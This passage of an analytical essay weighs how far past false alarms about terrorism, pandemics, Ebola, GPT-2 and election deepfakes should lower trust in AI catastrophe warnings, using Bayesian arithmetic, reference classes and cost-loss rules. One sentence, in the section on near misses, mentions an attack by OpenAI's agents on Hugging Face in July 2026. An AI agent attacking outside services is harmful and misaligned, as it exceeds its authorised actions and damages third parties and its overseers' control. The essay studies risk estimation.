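| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Lugar put the combined risk of some such attack at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The ten-year medians give almost the same answer if the four risks are independent:

1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 67%

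Lugar warned that the four risks aren't independent. A terrorist group with money and trained scientists might be capable of several kinds of attack, and without such a group all four kinds become less likely. The combined risk could therefore be well below 67%, though not below the 40% for a dirty bomb alone.

By early 2015, ten years after the survey, there had been no nuclear explosion, no biological attack with many deaths and no dirty bomb of the kind described. It is less clear whether there had been a chemical attack of the kind described. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007 and made hundreds of people ill, but the explosions, rather than the chlorine, seem to have caused most of the deaths.

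The typical respondent was not necessarily wrong, because estimates of 10% to 25% can be valid even if no attack occurs. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) took a different view, suggesting that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The combined 70% estimate was a miss, and so were the answers of the four experts who had said a nuclear attack within ten years was certain.

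Another question in the survey gives a fairer test because its answer is a number, which can be too high or too low. The experts' median forecast was that two more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within five years and four within ten. Only North Korea did. Most respondents expected one or two within five years, which was reasonable, but only 8 of 77 expected fewer than two within ten, so nearly the whole group guessed too high. Most of them had made careers in this field, and 79% of the group thought their country spent too little on it, so they may have been more worried than equally well-informed people elsewhere.

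### A bet that didn't settle the question

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", as quoted in Ridley's *Wuhan wager*. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

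Covid-19 easily killed enough people in time, so the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had called a laboratory origin more likely than not. The forecasting question they used, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

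In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) accepts that his win doesn't resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. Ridley, who favours the leak theory, argues that most of the agencies were never going to state a view. Members of a World Health Organization advisory group write in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. A reader's probability that Rees's warning came true should equal her probability of a laboratory leak. Someone who agrees with Pinker's 60% therefore can't count the warning as a false alarm, even though Pinker won the bet.

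### A worst case in the headlines

On 16 July 2009, England's chief medical officer gave 65,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case for swine influenza, and newspapers put the number in alarmist headlines. It came from multiplying the population by the share who might fall ill and the share of those who might die:

61 million × 30% × 0.35% ≈ 64,000

The mildest assumptions, with 5% falling ill and 0.1% of them dying, gave about 3,100.

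The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), recorded 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* concluded that the warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic". That figure was a worst case, and a milder outcome doesn't show that a worst case was wrong. But the recorded deaths were only about a seventh of the lowest figure in the planners' range, so the whole range seems to have been too high. Official counts miss some deaths, though, and Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* argues that the disease wasn't as mild as many people believe. If the true toll was ten times the recorded one, it would fall just inside the range, at about a fourteenth of the worst case.

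Planners overestimated how deadly the virus was partly because doctors mostly see people who are seriously ill. If 10 of 1,000 known patients die, the disease appears to kill 1% of those who catch it, but the true figure is 0.02% if another 49,000 people caught it and stayed at home. Blood tests can reveal those infections, but results weren't available until September 2009, after the first wave. Officials then lowered the worst case to 19,000 deaths, and in October to 1,000. Hine found that ministers had expected too much of the early models, which became extremely accurate once better data arrived.

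Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" and most of the press coverage highly responsible. But she observed that governments without good information tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. She recommended that ministers choose deliberately between planning for the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome while watching events closely. To choose, they would need to know how likely the worst case is. In a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials acknowledge that many people mistook the reasonable worst case for the likely one, because nobody had said how unlikely it was to be exceeded.

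### Ebola and the removed condition

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the best-known projection of the West African Ebola epidemic. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". They estimated that only one case in 2.5 was being reported, and correcting for this raised the total to 1.4 million.

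In the same paper's far more hopeful scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December. Each month's delay in starting the effort would roughly triple peak daily cases. Meltzer and colleagues added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" if governments delivered the help they had just promised. According to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014), the CDC's director was optimistic that the worst projection wouldn't come true.

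In September 2014, the CDC projected 550,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases, if efforts to control the epidemic didn't increase and people didn't change their behavior. The WHO had counted about 18,800 cases in the two countries by that date, so the projection for reported cases was about 29 times that number. Critics usually compare the 1.4 million with the epidemic's final count of about 28,600, a gap of almost 50 times. That comparison is unfair because the final count leaves out unreported cases and includes cases from Guinea and from after 20 January.

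### How many cases did the response prevent?

The number of prevented cases is the number that would have occurred without the response, minus the number that did occur. Nobody can observe the first number, so it has to come from a model. Someone who trusts the 550,000 completely will credit the response with preventing 531,000 cases, and the warning will then look perfect. But small changes in the growth rate have an enormous effect on such a projection. Starting from the 8,000 reported cases that Meltzer and colleagues projected for 30 September, the total 112 days later is

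cases = 8,000 × 2^(112 / D)

where D is the number of days in which cases double.

| Doubling time | Reported cases by 20 January 2015 |
|---|---|
| 18 days | 597,000 |
| 20 days | 388,000 |
| 30 days | 106,000 |
| 40 days | 56,000 |

If growth had slowed to a doubling every 30 days without any extra help, the projected number of cases would have fallen by more than four fifths. Growth may already have been slower than projected by 28 September, when the WHO had counted about 6,000 cases in the two countries, well short of the 8,000 projected for two days later. Most of the promised treatment units had not yet opened, so at least part of the gap was probably ordinary forecasting error. Meltzer and colleagues had warned that people might change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and that projecting only about three months ahead might be better.

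Researchers can get a more reliable estimate by comparing places where help arrived at different times. Treatment beds are a likely cause if transmission falls in each district soon after its beds open, but a change in behaviour is a better explanation if it falls everywhere at once. Adam Kucharski and colleagues used this approach in a model of 12 districts in Sierra Leone. In 2015 they estimated that extra beds had prevented about 56,600 cases, reported and unreported, by early February, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500.

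In Liberia, where the projected growth was fastest, foreign treatment units probably mattered less. The US military built 11, which treated only 28 Ebola patients in total because the epidemic was already shrinking when they opened. Safer burials, older treatment units and local organisers must have caused most of the decline. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* gives the example of Lofa county, where hospital beds and community engagement both helped reduce cases. We don't know how many people changed their behaviour because of warnings like the CDC's.

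A simple check for other cases is to work out how much the response would have had to prevent. Cutting swine influenza deaths from 65,000 to 457 would have meant preventing more than 99% of them. UPI (2010) reported the review's view that a slower response could have meant more deaths. That is reasonable, but vaccination didn't begin until 21 October 2009. By 29 October there had been 137 deaths, almost a third of the final total, so the vaccine came too late to explain most of the gap, and the virus was much milder than the worst case assumed.

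The comparison is even harder for terrorism. Lugar mentions in his survey that a programme he had helped to found had destroyed 6,624 former Soviet nuclear warheads. Perhaps one of those would otherwise have reached a terrorist, but we cannot observe what would have happened without the programme. The best safeguard is for forecasters to state in advance what action would be enough. Meltzer and colleagues did this with their target of 70%, whereas the commission demanded that the world act "decisively", which nobody could check.

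### AI's earlier alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, and watched for abuse between releases. OpenAI gave no probability or date and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, yet many newspapers reported that it had built an AI too dangerous to release. The alarm was therefore mostly a precaution that readers took for a forecast. In November, OpenAI published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

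The staged release can't be the reason so little happened. Two graduate students had already released their own copy of the largest model in August, after spending about $50,000 on computing, and from November anyone could download the original. No large increase in machine-written propaganda followed in the next year or two. AI-written fake articles and spam became common only later, with better and cheaper models, so OpenAI seems to have identified a real problem several years too early.

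Commentators warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) could decide some of the 2024 elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call with a deepfake of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary.

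Later studies found much less damage than expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during the British, French and European elections but found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

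These studies make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one in a close race. A lead of 0.8 percentage points is reversed if half a percent of voters switch to the other candidate, and no opinion poll could reliably detect why they switched. Deepfakes in private messages are also hard to count. People who predicted widespread disruption in 2024 were wrong, though others said only that it could happen, which isn't really a forecast.

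Experiments published in December 2025 point to a different danger, that of chatbots changing people's political views. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that, before the 2024 US election, a short conversation with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. They estimate that this was about four times the effect of traditional political advertising in earlier elections. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

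The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters would never do, so the effect in a real campaign would probably be smaller. But the quiet elections of 2024 are little comfort, because they tested how coming across fake videos affects voters' opinions rather than what would happen if millions of people talked to a persuasive chatbot.

### Dangers that forecasters underestimated

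Before Covid-19, British planners had allowed for 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. The influenza figure left out the effect of any countermeasures, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). By May 2023, doctors had recorded Covid-19 on more than 220,000 British death certificates, over 2,000 times the planners' figure for a new disease and less than a third of their figure for influenza. Comparing death tolls could therefore make the plans look either reckless or alarmist. A more useful criticism is that the country had stockpiled influenza drugs that did nothing against a coronavirus.

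Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* scores a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, but AI did reach that level.

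Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue in the 2025 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI's performance on the virology test, and the acceleration at Anthropic. They expected too much of AI on SWE-bench Verified and in the laboratory trial with novices. A forecaster who underestimates AI's progress can still overestimate its harm, for example by predicting too little growth in benchmark scores and revenue but worrying too much about elections.

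### Why remembered alarms are a biased sample

The next table collects the apparent overestimates with their original terms.

| Warning | Claim | Probability | Deadline | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2008 | Terrorists will use a weapon of mass destruction unless the world "acts decisively" | "More likely than not" | End of 2013 | No attack on the feared scale | Failed forecast |
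| Lugar's survey, 2005 | A nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack | "As much as 70%" | About 2015 | None clearly of the kind described | Failed forecast, for the combined figure |
| Rees's bet, 2017 | "Bioterror or bioerror" causes a million casualties within six months | None stated | Period starting by the end of 2020 | Rees lost under the agreed rule | Perhaps nothing, since the origin of Covid-19 is disputed |
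| Swine influenza, 2009 | Up to 65,000 British deaths as a "reasonable worst case" | None stated | None stated | 457 recorded deaths by March 2010 | Worst case read as a forecast |
| Ebola, 2014 | 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million with unreported ones, "without additional interventions" | None stated | 20 January 2015 | About 18,800 reported by then, and 28,600 in the whole epidemic | Condition removed, plus some forecasting error |
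| GPT-2, 2019 | People could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | None stated | None stated | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Precaution read as a forecast |
| Deepfakes, 2024 | Fakes could decide elections | Usually none | End of 2024 | No known case of a deepfake deciding a national election | Failed forecast, where it was one |

People remember warnings such as Yudkowsky's early predictions about nanotechnology largely because they seem to have been wrong. When a warning comes true, people mostly remember the disaster. A critic of AI warnings who lists well-known misses could therefore conclude too readily that such alarms are nearly always false. In July 2004, Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and far more people have heard of Katrina than of the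 exercise. A critic could count even that warning as an overestimate, because the exercise projected more than 60,000 deaths and Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people.

This kind of selection can inflate the apparent failure rate. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings came true, and people later retell half of the 80 false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. The remembered list contains 40 false alarms and 2 true warnings, so about 95% of warnings appear to have been false, when the real figure was 80%.

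People also tend to remember the most frightening number in a warning. Most people who recall the CDC's Ebola paper remember its figure of 1.4 million cases, and few remember the scenario in which the epidemic was almost over by 20 January 2015. That scenario was much closer to what happened. In the week ending 25 January, the three affected countries together reported fewer than 100 new confirmed cases for the first time since the previous June.

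Reassurances that turned out to be wrong are even harder to collect. A planner who leaves a disease off a list, or gives it a scenario with 100 deaths, rarely gets news coverage at the time. Lists of false alarms therefore leave out most underestimates.

A fairer sample would consist of forecasts recorded and selected before anyone knew the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's 38 questions come close to this. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. But the questions covered short-term trends, not rare disasters.

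## How far should false alarms and quiet years lower confidence?

A planner who has seen several warnings fail has to decide how much less to trust the next one. The best-known attempt to answer this question for AI is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), in which Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that many newcomers believed this mainly because Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a few per cent, which he still considered extremely high.

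### Garfinkel's examples and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote one of the most detailed replies. The table shows some of his answers beside Garfinkel's main examples.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Garfinkel's objection | Habryka's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default (1999) | It didn't arrive | Yudkowsky was about 20 and has disowned his views from that time |
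| His small team would build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 (2001) | The team built no such system | Yudkowsky called the dates a guess |
| A few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, could build an AI that takes over the world (2008) | AI progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data | Sudden progress at a single project is still likely |
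| The arguments for AI catastrophe justified a probability of around 50% (early 2010s) | The arguments had large gaps | The arguments were sound, and 50% was probably too low |

Only the first two claims are forecasts that clearly failed. The third looks worse in 2026 than when Garfinkel criticised it, because AI companies now earn more than $100 billion a year from systems that run in enormous data centres, and no takeoff has begun. The fourth is a disagreement about arguments, so a reader who finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing has no reason to count it as a mistake.

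Habryka compared Yudkowsky's old nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. As a teenager, Habryka had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel answered that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years of their working life trying to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one, so it is relevant despite its age, though it would matter less if Yudkowsky had learned from it. Garfinkel had found nothing in which Yudkowsky applied the lessons of that error to his AI forecasts. Habryka pointed to a passage that he read as Yudkowsky admitting he had known nothing about cognitive biases and had not used probabilities.

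Habryka also objected to how Garfinkel chose the examples, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the same community. Garfinkel had called the examples "cherry-picked" from the start. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the cases that came to mind first. He conceded that the post didn't properly support its conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

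A third group of replies concerned Yudkowsky's successes. Gwern, a writer who had followed his work since about 2003, recalled that in the 1990s many AI enthusiasts assumed any advanced AI would automatically be friendly. Far more researchers now take the danger seriously, and Gwern credited Yudkowsky with founding their field. Garfinkel replied with an example about nuclear war. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years, and everyone else raised their much lower estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine. That person had noticed something important, but 50% was probably still too high.

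Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who works on a new subject. People without embarrassing predictions have mostly made no bold ones. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, was closer to the truth about computing power and data, but he also praised CYC, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Ngo's point is a fair one about whose ideas deserve attention, but a weaker one about probabilities, because someone can be right to raise a subject and still be badly wrong about how likely the disaster is.

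### What a poor record does to a probability

A forecaster's record matters because it helps to show how often he would raise an alarm if there were no threat. Let p be the probability of the threat before the alarm, a the chance that he raises the alarm if the threat is real, and b the chance that he raises it anyway. The probability after the alarm is

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

The table starts from a probability of 5% and assumes that he would notice a real threat 90% of the time.

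| Chance of an alarm without a threat | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

If a reader thinks a threat has about a 5% chance of being real, an alarm from a forecaster who raises one about nearly everything should leave her estimate at about 5%. The alarm should lower her estimate only if he is less likely to raise alarms about real threats than about false ones, and hardly any forecasters are. Someone who argues that AI must be safe because Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology is treating an uninformative source as evidence of safety.

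The same arithmetic shows why Habryka's complaint about selection is important. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is either careful, and raises false alarms for 30% of harmless technologies, or alarmist, and does so for 80%. She starts from even odds and learns that he warned about two harmless technologies. The odds that he is alarmist rise to about 7 to 1. If she then learns that he had considered ten harmless technologies and warned about only those two, the odds become more than 3,000 to 1 that he is careful. The two alarms come from Garfinkel's list, but nobody has counted the technologies that Yudkowsky considered and didn't fear. There may not be many, since he has written mostly about AI.

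An overconfident source can still be useful. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen 30% of the time, readers should treat his 90% as 30%, which is still six times the base rate in the example. Ngo recommended roughly this approach to Yudkowsky's views, correcting his probabilities for overconfidence and then giving the result serious weight. But Yudkowsky has made too few checkable forecasts of this kind to show how large the correction should be. The Olympiad bet, which he won, is one of the few with a stated probability.

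Several people raising the same alarm should count as stronger evidence than one person raising it, but only if they reached their conclusions independently. A commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that Nate Soares, then the head of the research institute that Yudkowsky had helped to found, held very similar views. Another commenter replied that nobody was likely to get that job without sharing them. Two independent alarms with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a probability of 5% to 32%. If the second person would have agreed with the first regardless, the probability would rise only to 14%, the same as after one alarm.

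Readers can also examine the arguments directly. One commenter argued that nobody can test claims about future AI with simple experiments, so readers have to judge how far to trust a person mostly by the visible quality of his reasoning. Garfinkel agreed that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought that a newcomer would inevitably rely partly on other people's judgment. Both are right, because a forecaster's record is most useful for the parts of an argument that a reader can't check. His past overconfidence matters a great deal when she has to take his word that a step is obvious, but not once she has followed the proof herself.

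Yudkowsky's record therefore has little bearing on METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR uses different methods. A better reason to doubt the estimate is that evidence for it has been redacted.

### How the choice of past cases changes the answer

Forecasters often take a starting probability from a reference class. A simple rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as

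(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The next table applies it to four classes that a sceptic or a believer might reasonably pick.

| Reference class | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Seven well-known warnings, from Lugar's survey of terrorism experts to the 2024 deepfakes | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| The same seven, if Covid-19 came from a laboratory | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Yudkowsky's two clear early forecasts | 0 of 2 | 25% |
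| Six recent questions on which AI could beat forecasters' expectations | 4 of 6 | 63% |

The estimates run from 11% to 63%, and none of the classes fits well. The seven warnings were listed because they seemed wrong, so their failure rate is too high. With only two cases, the 25% comes mostly from the rule itself, which gives 50% when there is no evidence. The six AI questions include the Olympiad and the virology test, where AI did better than forecasters expected, and the laboratory trial with novices, where it did worse. These questions concern what AI can do, and a capable AI might still cause no disaster.

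A reader can use more than one class by splitting the warning into steps. They might take 63% as the chance that AI becomes as capable as a warning assumes, and 11% as the chance that a disaster follows. Multiplying them gives about 7%. The 11% is probably too low for this purpose, because some of the old warnings failed at the first step. Terrorists, for example, apparently never obtained a nuclear weapon, so their case is little evidence of what happens after someone obtains a dangerous capability.

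A reader can easily count a warning twice here. The 11% is already an estimate of how often warnings come true. If she starts from 11% and raises it because somebody has issued a warning, she uses the warning both to choose the class and to update. She can avoid this by either starting from the chance of the threat before any warning, as in the 5% example, and then updating on the warning, or using the share of warnings that come true without raising it.

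### What a quiet year shows

Every year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is low, but usually less than people expect. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to two accounts of AI. On one, the hazard rate is 10%, and on the other it is 1%. After n quiet years, the probability of the higher hazard is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

| Quiet years | Probability of the 10% hazard | Chance of a catastrophe next year |
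|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 43% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |

The three quiet years since 2023 barely change the outlook, because even under the more dangerous account the chance of three such years was 73%. Sceptics who cite those years as proof that the warnings were empty are overstating the evidence.

A confident deadline is far easier to test. Suppose the first forecaster had said a catastrophe was 90% likely within those three years, while the second kept to 1% a year. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the first forecaster's account falls from 50% to about 9%. The account that gave 10% a year would need about 24 quiet years to fall that far. Yudkowsky attached no probability to his guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, so we can't say exactly how much credibility he should lose for it.

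A scenario that places no danger before 2027 loses no credibility when 2024, 2025 and 2026 pass without a catastrophe. If it starts at even odds with a rival scenario with a 1% risk in each of those years, its probability rises from 50% to 51%. *AI 2027* is in this position, so readers have to judge it by its intermediate predictions. They should also keep its original dates on record, because a forecaster who postpones the start of the danger by a year every December will never lose credibility under this calculation.

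The table assumes a constant hazard, which is unrealistic for a technology that improves every year. Quiet years with weaker AI systems are poor evidence about years with much stronger ones. Suppose the risk under the dangerous account is 1%, 2% and 4% in three successive years and keeps doubling, while the risk under the safe account is always zero. After three quiet years, the probability of the dangerous account falls only from 50% to 48%. Under that account, the risk in the fourth year is 8%, more than in the previous three together.

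Smaller incidents can distinguish between the accounts sooner because they are more common. Suppose both accounts expect 20 serious incidents for every catastrophe. A 10% hazard then implies about two incidents a year, and a 1% hazard about one every five years. Two serious incidents in a single year would favour the higher hazard by more than 16 to 1, so a year without a catastrophe is weak reassurance if it included several near misses. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be such an incident. But near misses are only a rough guide to the size of the danger, because nobody knows how many incidents to expect per catastrophe, and that number may grow if companies learn from each incident.

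### What if someone slowed things down?

A quiet year is also weaker evidence against the dangerous account if precautions helped keep it quiet. That account may have predicted a 10% risk only if development continued at full speed. Suppose companies paused whenever their systems looked most dangerous, which halved the risk under both accounts. Three quiet years would then lower confidence in the dangerous account to 47% instead of 43%.

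The training pauses of 2026 probably had a smaller effect. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and paused some other training for two weeks that summer. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if the danger were spread evenly over the year and every company had stopped, a two-week pause would have lowered a 10% yearly risk to only 9.6%. Other companies continued, so the reduction was even smaller, unless OpenAI stopped at an unusually dangerous moment.

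That exception is hard to rule out because a company is most likely to pause just after an incident, when its systems may be more dangerous than usual. Forecasters should say beforehand how much a pause of a given length would lower their estimate, so that they can't use a pause to excuse any failed prediction. If one company stops for two weeks, a forecaster who had predicted a catastrophe that year with 90% confidence should still lose most of the credibility she would have lost without the pause.

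### Does survival bias the record?

Some philosophers and scientists think quiet years should reassure us even less, because nobody could observe a history that ended in extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events happened in the past, and the paper argues that this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

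An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), explains the effect with a toy model. Suppose 500 of 1,000 planets suffer a catastrophe, and 90% of those catastrophes prevent intelligent life. That leaves 50 inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past and 500 without one. Only 9% of inhabited planets have a catastrophe on record, although half of all planets suffered one. If P is the true probability of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that it prevents observers, the record understates P by a factor of

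(1 − P × Q) / (1 − Q)

Here the factor is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 1. The same paper applies the idea to the impact that helped end the age of the dinosaurs. It argues that only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes would have caused an extinction that led to humans. The impacts in our past are therefore not a random sample of possible impacts.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues against the claim that this creates a bias like survivorship bias, in which people judge a risky business by the firms that are still open. In the example of the two accounts of AI, the forecaster's survival is itself evidence. It had a 73% chance under the dangerous (10%) account and a 97% chance under the safe one, so her confidence in the dangerous account should fall from 50% to 43%. Someone who accepts the survivorship argument might leave it at 50%, reasoning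 that she could only ever have observed quiet years and so learns nothing from observing them.

The philosopher John Leslie illustrates the same point with a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He should strongly suspect that they meant to miss.

Both sides are partly right about the toy model. Suppose there are 100 worlds with a 10% yearly risk of extinction and 100 with a 1% risk. After 20 years, about 12 of the first group and 82 of the second survive. People in those 12 dangerous worlds will probably underestimate their risk if they judge by their peaceful history, as Ćirković and colleagues warn. But someone who knows only that her world has survived should put the chance that it is dangerous at 12 in 94, or about 13%, which matches the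 ordinary calculation. Raising that figure would make her less accurate on average.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate from past frequencies is probably fine, though its author admits that the argument may contain a mistake, given how many smart people accept the opposing one. People who accept the opposing argument usually hold that we should take our own existence for granted and not treat it as evidence. For AI, the dispute makes little practical difference so far, because after three quiet years confidence in the 10% account is between 43% and 50% whichever side is right. The dispute also doesn't apply to disasters that leave most people alive. A cyberattack or an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have left many witnesses, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence.

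### When to act on a doubtful warning

A planner doesn't have to settle every dispute about a probability, because she only needs to know whether it is high enough to act on. Meteorologists use a simple rule for this. If protection costs C and would avoid a loss of L, it is worth buying when

p > C / L

Suppose a government can spend $20 million on backup systems that would keep its hospitals running during a severe cyberattack and avoid $1 billion of damage. The systems are worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 2%, so the government should buy them whether it trusts a warning that raises its estimate to 14% or thinks the source so unreliable that the risk is only 5.6%. If the systems cost $100 million, the threshold is 10%, and the decision depends on the source's record. At $200 million, the threshold is 20%, and neither estimate is high enough to justify buying them.

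L is the avoidable loss, which may be much smaller than the total damage. If the backup systems would save only a fifth of the hospitals' losses, L falls to $200 million, and even the $20 million version is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%. The avoidable loss also depends on timing. If the systems take a year to install and the warning time is four months, a government that waits for a clear sign will avoid almost none of the loss, so it has to decide while the probability is still uncertain. If the warning time is longer than the installation time, it can pay for monitoring first and buy the systems later.

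Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on Garfinkel's post about how often exact probabilities affect decisions. Ngo thought that being wrong by a factor of two would rarely change whether a funder should support a project, because so much else about it is uncertain. Shah gave the counterexample of work to prevent extinction by pandemics. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, as people had told him Yudkowsky believed, preventing a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, it helps in one future in two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was closer to 95%, which would still leave a tenfold difference. Ngo's point holds for cheap measures that would be worth funding even if the risk were far below every estimate in dispute, but not for choices between expensive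 projects.

The rule becomes less helpful when the loss is human extinction. If a planner values that loss at $1,000 trillion, a measure that costs $1 billion passes at a probability of one in a million, and measures against many far-fetched dangers might pass too. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, or say how much of the loss a given measure would avoid. The planner can still compare measures and start with those that avoid the most loss per dollar.

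Acting on an exaggerated warning also does harm that isn't financial. Garfinkel worried that an excessive belief in doom leads people to neglect other dangers, makes many of them anxious and damages the field's reputation. He also took seriously the small chance that someone who expected to die soon would do something drastic and harmful.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A planner who follows the rule should expect most of her alarms to be false. If protection is worthwhile at a 2% chance of catastrophe, she can be right to issue an alarm that has a 98% chance of being false. But people may then ignore the next one.

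Researchers have studied this mostly with tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about 75% of them are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent local warnings had more often been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places.

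In a 2017 Christian Science Monitor report, *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Alabama weather forecaster James Spann blames false alarms for deaths in the 2011 tornadoes. Almost 80% of warnings around Birmingham had been false. His judgment isn't independent proof, since one season can't show how many people would have taken shelter if fewer warnings had been false.

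Surveys give a more reassuring picture. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and concluded that worries about a complacent public may be exaggerated. The share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they would take protective action. But surveys record what people say they do, which may be more sensible than what they do during a real warning. Casualty figures reflect real behaviour, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes. False alarms probably do make people less responsive to warnings, but by less than the fable suggests, since most people evidently don't ignore warnings completely.

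A planner can add the lost trust to the cost-loss rule. If a false alarm does damage D by making people less responsive next time, she should act when

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

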